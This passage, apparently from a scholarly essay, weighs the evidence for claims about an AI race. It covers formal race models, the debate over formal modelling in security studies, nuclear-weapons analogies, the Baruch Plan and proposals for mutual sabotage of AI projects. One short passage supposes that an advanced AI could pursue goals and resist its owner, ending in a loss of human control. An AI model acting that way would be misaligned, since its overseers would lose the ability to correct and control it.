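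Almost thirty years later, the political scientist Robert Powell turned the argument into a formal model and found a missing premise. As Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow explain in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, mutual fear leads to a deliberate nuclear war only if neither government can end the crisis by giving up what is at stake. A reviewer in 1960 could have asked about this premise without knowing of any nuclear crisis.

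Neither book had to meet a journal's demand for cases. Harcourt, Brace, a commercial publisher, published Brodie's, and Harvard University Press published Schelling's, though he had published parts of it earlier in the new *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. *International Security* did not yet exist. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, whom Walt quotes, later called this early theory "astonishingly fecund" but judged many of its concepts badly underdeveloped.

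### A race between two laboratories

The best-known formal model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which analyses a race in which a team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The paper is only a few pages long. It first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society*, which is not an IR journal, published it in 2016.

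Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

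Suppose two laboratories have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and µ and enmity are both 1. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 0.01, and winning is worth s. But the cut makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases in which the laboratory would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s is 0.5. The stronger laboratory then wins by 0.3 to 0, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

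If each laboratory knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins by 0.4 to 0.25, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The weaker one cuts safety more because it is less likely to win and so has less to lose.

If both capabilities are public, the weaker laboratory drops all precautions and scores 0.5. The stronger one has to match that score, so its safety can be no higher than the gap between their capabilities. It cuts its safety to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70 per cent.

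The table gives the average probability of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ at 1.

| What each laboratory knows | Two laboratories, enmity 1 | Two laboratories, enmity 0.5 | Five laboratories, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

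In every column, the risk is lowest when laboratories know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, though one might expect rivals who know where they stand to behave more sensibly. It is less clear whether a laboratory that knows its own capability should also learn its rival's. At enmity 0.5, publishing everybody's capability lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. But if enmity is 1 and µ is 2, so that capability matters more than skimping on safety, publication raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

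Adding teams always makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or public, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners there, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

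### What happens when luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this unrealistic because research depends partly on luck. They published their version in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, one of the twelve journals in the TRIP database. In it, two states race to develop a dangerous new military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system.

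They keep the same payoffs but replace the rule that decides the winner. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

probability that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

They call m the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is a matter of pure chance, and as m grows, the rule approaches the original one. They expect m to be low early in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

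With this rule, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only if the race is highly decisive. In the main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the ranking reverses at an m of about 6. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is larger at low values of m.

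The outcome depends heavily on m when two equally capable states know they are equal and enmity is 1. Under the original rule the gap is zero, so the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Under the new rule, cutting safety by a small amount raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times that amount, and winning is worth s. The cut also lowers the state's expected payoff by half that amount, because it wins half the time. The gain and loss balance when s = 2/m, and if m is 2 or less, both states choose complete safety.

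If m is 10, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster between equals is 80 per cent. If m is 5, the same lead wins 62 per cent of the time and the risk is 60 per cent. If m is 2, the lead wins 55 per cent of the time and the risk is zero. Two referees could therefore agree on everything else in the model, but if one thought this lead wins 55 per cent of the time and the other 73 per cent, they would put the risk of disaster at zero and 80 per cent respectively.

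Other realistic changes to the model increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser runs risky tests too, as both superpowers did in the space race. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it invests less in it. In the example of the two laboratories that know nothing, suppose the loser's precautions count for as much as the winner's. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent. So a critic may be right that the original model is too simple and still not know whether it overstates or understates the risk.

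Even the effect of a wide gap is uncertain. In the model of a race between two laboratories, a bigger public lead always makes the winner safer. Stafford and others modelled a race over time and found, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that a bigger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the state that is behind waits until it has drawn level before deploying a risky technology, provided that the two states are only moderately hostile or that the one behind is fairly weak.

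### Four past races as illustrations

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with one historical example for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (private or public).

The most striking example is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This fits the finding that a state takes more risks when it thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival's true capability.

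The space race is the example of a small, public gap. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had neglected, and its first attempt failed in December 1957. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, is the example of a small gap with private information. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the example of a large, public gap. Under it, countries such as Argentina and Brazil did not race to build weapons they had the skills to make.

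A case researcher would probably object that four examples, one for each prediction, show only that the authors could find a match for each. The examples also concern different risks from the model's, in which a disaster is an accident with the technology that harms everybody. The missile example is about an arms build-up, and the South African one is about proliferation. The closest real accident they mention is the anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which they date to 1982 instead of 1979. They also call South Africa's first bomb thermonuclear, though it was a simpler fission weapon. These errors don't affect the mathematics, but they suggest that reviewers checked the history less closely.

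Their account of decisiveness is more careful. They admit that m is hard to measure and use scientists' expressions of certainty as a substitute. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and American spending was about to rise sharply. The project later went ahead with its first test, although Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Greater certainty may well have made the Americans less cautious. But by 1942 they were also at war with Germany, so enmity had risen along with m, and it is impossible to separate the effects of the two from one case.

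### The quarrel of 1999

Security scholars had already debated how much a model is worth without evidence. Walt published *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* in *International Security* in spring 1999, and several modellers replied in the same journal that autumn. Walt accepted that mathematics helps theorists avoid contradictions. But he also wanted theories to be original and to hold up against real events, and he thought recent formal work did poorly on both.

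He counted the articles with formal models that four leading journals published between 1989 and 1998. Only 35 of the 89 contained systematic evidence. His list of works with no evidence at all included Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which *International Organization* had published anyway.

Walt also doubted many of the assumptions. Modellers often assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, but experiments show that people don't. The race models are open to a similar doubt, because they assume that states know the exact odds of facing a rival of any given strength. Many games also have several equilibria, and logic alone can't determine which will occur.

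One of Walt's examples shows how a consistent theory can be wrong. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose built a model of the balance of power in which a state threatened with elimination gives resources to the strongest state until that state holds exactly half of the total. The others must then unite against it, and every state survives. Walt replied that real governments are notoriously unwilling to give their resources to stronger rivals.

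The modellers disagreed with him about what his figures meant. In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell took the same 40 per cent as a sign that modellers cared about evidence. He argued that the first models in a series often go untested, as do influential works without mathematics, such as Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics*. He compared formalisation to an accounting standard that lets outsiders see how an author reached a result. For example, John Mearsheimer claimed that five assumptions imply that states try to maximise their relative power, but noted that other realists thought states mainly wanted to preserve the existing balance. Powell objected that nobody can tell which unstated assumption divides them without a more explicit argument.

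Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow put consistency before everything else. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so no evidence could count against a theory that contains them. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, called formal models "the strongest possible protection against improper argumentation". According to Wilson Quarterly's *A New Science of Politics?*, Niou and Ordeshook described the rest of the discipline as "mired in imprecision". But in *Return of the Luddites*, they conceded that formal work on security seldom starts from a well-documented pattern that needs explaining.

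Some formal models have predicted events well. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow cite a forecasting model that predicted the succession to Ayatollah Khomeini five years before his death. Stanley Feder of the CIA reported that the model was right about 90 per cent of the time. However, its users relied on experts for its input data, and no expert can supply comparable data on how governments would behave just before the arrival of superintelligence.

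In his rejoinder, *A Model Disagreement* (1999), Walt still found few powerful new insights in recent formal work, though he valued its contributions and wanted the field to keep a variety of methods. His later article with Mearsheimer, which attacked routine hypothesis testing for using too little theory, is consistent with his earlier complaint about untested theories.

Powell's reply to the count was the better one, because a field can divide building and testing models among different articles. But his defence assumes that somebody can test the models later. Scholars could compare Fearon's argument with centuries of wars as soon as it appeared. They may not be able to test the race models until the race itself takes place, and if it ends in the disaster the models describe, the test will come too late to be useful.

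### What a referee can check

A referee can check whether a formal model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, though even this check can fail. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow admit that a surprising equilibrium they published with Ethan Zorick in the *American Political Science Review* in 1997 resulted from a mathematical error. Reviewers missed the error, and they say it was found because all their assumptions were explicit. An equally serious error in a verbal argument about superintelligence might have started a years-long debate.

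A referee can also ask what happens when an assumption changes, and what the author has left out. In both race models, nobody can leave the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons. The omission resembles the one Powell found in Schelling's argument, and it could matter as much.

Neither model includes an attack either. The competitors can only do research and choose their precautions, so these results can't support the claim that a state near superintelligence will provoke its rivals to strike. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention preventive attack as a separate danger but don't model it. To study it, a modeller would have to let a state sabotage its rival, and specify what the state knows when it decides and what happens if the sabotage fails.

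A model can refute a universal claim without any data. The model of a race between two laboratories shows that knowing more about each other's progress does not always make rivals safer, though many people would assume it does. Anyone who still makes the general claim has to say which of the model's assumptions fails in reality. A journal could publish that result today on its logic alone.

But a referee cannot verify the numbers. The 67 per cent risk comes from setting µ and enmity at 1, and no one knows how to measure either for a real laboratory. The proofs also cannot show whether real competitors cut their precautions when they learn that a rival is close behind. Researchers could look for evidence by, for example, comparing how long AI companies test new systems before and after a competitor's release. A referee could reasonably ask for such a comparison, even though today's companies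 may be a poor guide to governments close to superintelligence.

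## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Governments have raced once before to build an unprecedented weapon, so authors who want a historical case for their claims about superintelligence usually turn to the atomic bomb. Its makers left minutes, memoirs and dates, which a formal model lacks. The comparison helps only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that mattered.

In a historical analogy, an author infers that a target case will have outcome Y because it shares feature X with a source case that had Y. This works only if X helped to cause Y. Nuclear weapons and superintelligence both depend on unusually gifted scientists, but that is no basis for inferring anything about war. By contrast, Israel may have bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 because its leaders feared they would soon be unable to stop Iraq. If so, and if another government would have the same fear about a rival's data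 centre, the comparison is some evidence that it might attack the data centre.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is the standard study of how governments reason in this way. Khong examined the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam and concluded that officials used analogies to reason about the war as well as to persuade the public. They used analogies to define the problem, judge the stakes and identify options, and then to assess whether each option would work, whether it was right and what could go wrong. Lyndon Johnson's advisers used the Korean War for all six purposes. In Korea, communists had attacked from the north, American troops had stopped them, and China had entered the war when those troops advanced too far north. Khong uses China's entry to explain why Johnson escalated gradually in Vietnam.

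George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. He persuaded almost none of his colleagues. Khong found that officials tended to choose analogies because of superficial similarities and to keep them even when the evidence contradicted them. People who call for an AI "Manhattan Project" may be making the same mistake, since the phrase implies an enemy, a race and a remedy before anybody has checked that the situations match.

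In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials to sort their beliefs about the present into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume, and then to list the likenesses and differences between the old case and the new one. In 1976, after a new strain of flu killed a soldier at an American army camp, officials who had the pandemic of 1918 in mind set out to vaccinate the whole country. They vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and they stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. Neustadt and May admired a doctor, Russell Alexander, who had asked what new information would change his colleagues' minds. Reviewers ask much the same question when they request a testable hypothesis.

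### Likenesses and differences

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the programme? | Often, from reactors, enrichment plants and tests | They can see large data centres, but not what runs on them |
| Are the inputs scarce? | Yes: plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Yes for the best chips, less so for ideas |
| Can a thief copy the product? | No, every bomb needs its own material | Yes, a finished model is a set of files |
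| Who develops it? | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Can inspectors check an agreement? | Often, if they get access | They could count chips, but would struggle to check their use |
| Can the thing itself act? | No | Yes, increasingly |

The strongest similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is that both depend on scarce inputs. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that most advanced chips depend on a handful of American, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch companies, and he proposes a verification system modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, inspectors could ask a country to account for nearly all the computing its large clusters could have done. But he doubts that anyone could tell from the outside whether a cluster was doing civilian or military work.

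The ease of copying AI models is probably the difference that most weakens the comparison. A country that steals a bomb design still has to find uranium or plutonium, but a thief with a copy of an AI model can run it on any suitable hardware. For the same reason, a saboteur who wrecks a data centre may leave the model intact on a backup elsewhere.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list further differences. Extra warheads add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The danger of a bomb is also easy to grasp, while AI accidents can seem far-fetched to people who do not accept the theory behind the warning. They also described AI research as fairly open, but the leading companies have since become much more secretive, making the two technologies more alike in this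 respect.

Nuclear history has no equivalent to the last row of the table. A bomb may go off by accident, but it cannot pursue a goal or resist its owner. The comparison is about how governments and scientists behave, so it provides no evidence that people will lose control of a superintelligence.

### An offer to give up the bomb

From 1944 to 1946, officials in the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, seriously discussed giving them up. The physicist Niels Bohr began the discussion by urging Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly persuaded the president that he might be a security risk.

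In March 1946 a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the most detailed proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Because they did not trust inspection alone, they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The Americans would hand over their bombs in stages.

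President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, and Baruch revised it before doing so. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, and a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs within three months, and insisted on keeping the veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

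Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several fatal weaknesses. One was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Another weakness was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that Stalin thought vital to Soviet security.

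Many American officials did not much want the plan to succeed either. They expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb a year later. Baruch's personal failings made things worse. He altered the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the people who wrote it, and he spent months fighting over a veto that hardly mattered, since other countries could go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council decided.

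Zaidi and Dafoe say the failure of international control of nuclear weapons was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They also warn that the episode is in some ways a single observation. A reviewer would say that these two points together rule out the most tempting lesson, that international control of AI will fail because control of the bomb did. If several causes were each enough, one failure cannot show which of them would matter next time. Zaidi and Dafoe respond by relying less on the outcome than on the many smaller decisions along the way, much as George and Bennett recommend for any single case.

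The conflict between inspection and secrecy survives this objection best, because the evidence for it doesn't come from 1946 alone. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory around it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), published in the *American Political Science Review*. This supposed obstacle to agreement also weakened later. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos without anyone entering the other country, and the superpowers signed their first agreement limiting strategic arms. An author can therefore argue that agreements become possible when monitoring reveals less, and ask whether methods such as Brundage's could make this kind of monitoring possible for data centres.

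*The Baruch Plan*, a study the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued soon after the 1972 agreements, presented the plan's failure in 1946 as useful preparation for the next round of arms talks. By then both sides had thousands of warheads, so neither had a monopoly to give up. The United States and China would be in a similar position if they negotiated while their AI programmes were close, though they would still need to inspect each other's computers.

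### Scientists who saw the danger coming

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) focuses more on how scientists behaved before the bomb existed. He stresses that teams in many countries knew in advance how much the technology might change the world and tried to build it anyway. The physicists of 1939 were also reasoning about something that had not yet been built, and we can check what they got right. Their case therefore answers the complaint that nobody can say anything useful about an invention before it exists.

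The physicists were right about the main thing, that a chain reaction was possible, but they were less good at acting together. Leo Szilard asked colleagues in early 1939 to keep their results secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. When physicists in America did stop publishing, the silence was itself a clue. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that articles on fission had vanished from the American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

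The scientists also misjudged Germany's progress. Many joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but in 1942 German officials decided against an all-out effort to build one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 when he heard that the Germans had given up, and hardly anyone followed him. Groves made the opposite error and underestimated Soviet progress. These cases suggest that governments and scientists are poor judges of a secret rival's progress and can err in either direction.

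The closest precedent for fears about superintelligence dates from July 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the project went on. Even so, a Los Alamos report from 1946, a year after the first test, called further work on the question highly desirable.

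In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord compares that calculation with one that went wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of the lithium in it would add almost nothing to the yield. They expected about six megatons and got fifteen, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Excellent physicists therefore got one right and one wrong of two important calculations about kinds of explosion nobody had yet produced. Two cases can't give an error rate, but they refute the claim that experts can simply be trusted to work out such dangers beforehand.

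Bethe could work from measured properties of nitrogen and an established theory of how heat escapes, but AI researchers have no equivalent theory of how a system far more capable than its makers would behave. A reviewer could take this as a reason to worry more than Teller did or to give the warnings less weight, and the history of the bomb doesn't show which is right.

### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

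Like nuclear deterrence, the scheme Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a threat. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under their scheme a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it reaches superintelligence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the logic of mutual assured destruction applies to AI. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line. AI research has no line that clear, because AI systems gradually take over more of the work.

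The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, set out the doubts more systematically. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes seven conditions from general work on deterrence and applies them one at a time. The forbidden act must be impossible without crossing a line, and the defender must be able to see the line crossed and know in advance where it is. The defender must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the value of the prize, and the other government must care about that harm.

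According to MIRI, the biggest problem for mutual sabotage is the line that would trigger an attack. A state would need inspectors inside a rival's laboratories to know when to attack, but under the scheme it would get them only by threatening an attack. It is also unclear whether sabotage could stop a project. Developers can restore a copy saved before the damage, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

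A further objection concerns what each side stands to lose. A government that launches a nuclear attack loses its cities, and one that refrains keeps them. A government whose AI project a rival sabotages loses the project, but so does one that gives it up. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this problem, and simple arithmetic shows how serious it is. Let G be the value of reaching superintelligence, q the probability that sabotage stops the attempt, and c whatever the sabotaged state loses beyond the project itself. Racing pays if:

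(1 − q) × G > q × c

If c is zero, racing is worthwhile whenever sabotage has any chance of failing (q below 1). If c is a quarter of G, sabotage must succeed more than 80 per cent of the time to make racing a loss on average. To deter racing strongly with unreliable sabotage, a government has to threaten things other than the AI project, and the threat then starts to resemble one of ordinary war.

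Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that the parallel with mutual destruction was only "pedagogical" and that critics should not judge sabotage by the rules of retaliation. A threat to disable a project can work even if nobody knows who carried it out. They do propose a line, a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help, and they expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to react. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and its refusal to negotiate would show others that stronger measures were justified. In the notation above, these are reasons to think c is well above zero.

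They also think a line can be useful without being exact. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. A reviewer would remember that non-events of this kind prove little. Gartzke would say that nobody has attacked the grid because nobody would gain by it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that mutual sabotage need not meet the same conditions as mutual destruction. But if the two work differently, the decades without nuclear war are no longer evidence for mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare their scheme to the American campaign to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is an improvement on arguing from the absence of nuclear war, because the campaign is a real case that an author can study.

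Deterrence failed in Iran's case. Iran went on enriching uranium through years of sanctions, sabotage and assassinations, and in June 2025 first Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment sites. The episode supports the claim that states attack programmes they fear, but it counts against the claim that the threat of attack will keep a determined rival from going ahead, which stable deterrence requires. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to strike back with.

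Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a more cautious lesson in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter an adversary's new weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable, because they think rivals may read heavy protection of data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Both sides can cite the Cold War. Planners protected their missiles to ride out an attack, but in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, partly because each feared that the other might come to feel safe enough to strike.

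### Who attacks a nuclear programme

Fuhrmann and Kreps's dataset is the best available guide to which governments resort to force. Each entry covers two states in one year, one of which had nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons. Attacks were rare, so Fuhrmann and Kreps also included serious plans to attack, which gave them more cases to analyse.

They found that attacks and plans to attack were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the government building the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two states had very different foreign policy interests. They take all three as signs of how threatened the potential attacker felt. This result is useful to anyone writing about AI because it concerns the attacker's motives, which need not depend on the type of technology.

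We can cautiously apply the three findings to the United States and China. The two fought in Korea, and their interests diverge widely. Only China is autocratic, so on this evidence an American attack on a Chinese programme would be more likely than the reverse.

The cases behind the statistics support the preventive-attack claim less than the statistics do. In the Second World War the Allies sabotaged and bombed the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany. Iranian aircraft attacked Iraq's reactor in 1980, the year before Israel destroyed it. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr, and American aircraft hit Iraqi sites in 1991. Only the Israeli strike took place outside an ongoing war. A government that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime would therefore have very few precedents.

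Governments have also often considered an attack and held back. American officials considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and Indian officials considered attacking Pakistan in the 1980s. All three target countries later built nuclear weapons.

The most important limit on the dataset's use here is that it excludes targets that already have nuclear weapons, as both leading AI powers do. In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese forces had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union never carried out the strike. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, however. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia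 did not use a nuclear weapon in return. But the two countries had already been at war for more than three years, so Ukraine had less reason to fear starting a war than a country at peace would.

Even a successful attack may not end a nuclear programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's "Revisiting Osirak" (*International Security*, 2011) argued that Iraq's leaders had not been firmly committed to building a bomb before the Israeli strike, and that Saddam Hussein began a determined and secret effort afterwards. Syria, by contrast, doesn't appear to have rebuilt after the 2007 strike on its reactor. A government that sabotaged a private AI company in a rival state might similarly push that state to take over the work and hide it.

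Writers on AI might borrow one piece of nuclear history more directly. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January they exchange lists of them. They have fought since, in 1999 and 2025, without openly breaking the agreement. A modest article could use this historical case to ask what made the agreement acceptable to two hostile governments and whether the same conditions hold for data centres.

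### Does a nuclear advantage help in a crisis?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a state with a large lead in AI could make others do what it wants. Nuclear history should be a good test of such assumptions, because for decades some states had far more nuclear weapons than their opponents. In 2013, *International Organization* published two statistical studies of the question in the same issue, which appeared to reach different answers.

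Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* covered 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He divided them into 26 pairs of opponents and looked at each pair from both sides, which gave him 52 observations. He mainly tested whether states with more warheads than their opponents were more likely to achieve their basic goals. The side with more warheads did so in 54 per cent of cases and the side with fewer in 15 per cent. The difference remained when he allowed for other influences, such as conventional military strength. He reasoned that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a greater risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first.

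Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* examined 210 threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001. In each, a state demanded that another change its behaviour, for instance by giving up territory, and threatened force if it refused. Targets complied about a fifth of the time when the threat came from a nuclear state and about a third of the time when it came from a non-nuclear state. After allowing for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made targets more likely to comply.

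The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compared states with nuclear weapons to states without them. In Kroenig's data, a state could also achieve its goals by keeping what it had, which is usually easier than making another state give something up. Still, a politician deciding whether a nuclear advantage is worth having would get opposite advice from the two studies.

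Kroenig's percentages also rest on a small number of cases. The 54 and 15 per cent correspond to 14 successes and four. If historians persuaded him that five of the 14 were draws, the superior side's success rate would drop to 35 per cent. And the crises aren't independent, since the same two superpowers took part in many of them.

Francis Gavin, a historian, objected to the statistical study of nuclear crises in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Nuclear Weapons* (2014), an essay for the online forum H-Diplo. He thought a few confrontations mattered far more than the rest, above all the one over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. A dataset splits that confrontation into separate crises and gives each the same weight as a much less dangerous quarrel. He wanted scholars to investigate whether nuclear superiority mattered by reading what Kennedy, Khrushchev and their advisers said and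 wrote at the time. He also pointed out that comparing crises cannot easily explain the absence of nuclear war, which is what people most want to understand.

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser disagreed about whether nuclear superiority helps a state in a crisis, but they replied together in *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security* (2014). They argued that one crisis, however well documented, cannot show whether superiority helps in general. Historians with access to the same archives still disagree about whether it helped Kennedy in 1962. Scholars who use statistics must state how they code each case, and readers can change the coding and see how the results change. The three did not claim that statistics made archives unnecessary.

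Gavin's opponents are more persuasive about general claims, because anyone who says that nuclear superiority wins crises is already comparing cases, whether or not they count them. Gavin is more persuasive about what can be concluded from the existing cases. The dispute is sobering for writers on superintelligence, whoever is right, because scholars had about seven decades of nuclear crises and many declassified documents to study, and still could not agree on whether an advantage in nuclear weapons helps a state get its way.

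Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons may be more useful than their results. They argued that a threat works best when a state could seize what it is demanding and when carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions poorly, because they destroy the thing in dispute and provoke outrage. AI that made conventional forces cheap, precise and overwhelming might meet both well. But Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. He compares ordinary wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A militarily weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. His example is North Korea, a small, poor country that no rival dares to invade.

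The years of the American monopoly support the same conclusion. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Secretary of State James Byrnes first took a hard line but turned to cooperation in late 1945, when he saw that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. Although only the United States had this decisive weapon, Byrnes won few concessions with it.

### Claims a sceptical reviewer could accept

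The claim that governments will seriously consider sabotaging a rival's most advanced AI projects is defensible. Governments have repeatedly considered sabotaging nuclear programmes, for reasons that Fuhrmann and Kreps's data help to identify. The historical record does not support the stronger claim that they "will act", particularly if the target has nuclear weapons. A reviewer should ask the author to replace that claim with the conditions that make an attack more or less likely.

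The claim that states will find it hard to verify an agreement on AI without exposing secrets is at least as well supported. It rests on a theory, a well-documented failure in 1946 and later agreements that succeeded after monitoring became less intrusive. An author would still have to show that monitoring computers is more like inspecting Soviet factories than like counting silos, a question engineers could help to answer now.

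It would also be reasonable to claim that governments will misjudge how close a secret rival is to succeeding. Past estimates have erred in both directions, and intelligence services would face much the same difficulty with AI. This claim may be the most useful of the three, because it suggests that a government could attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

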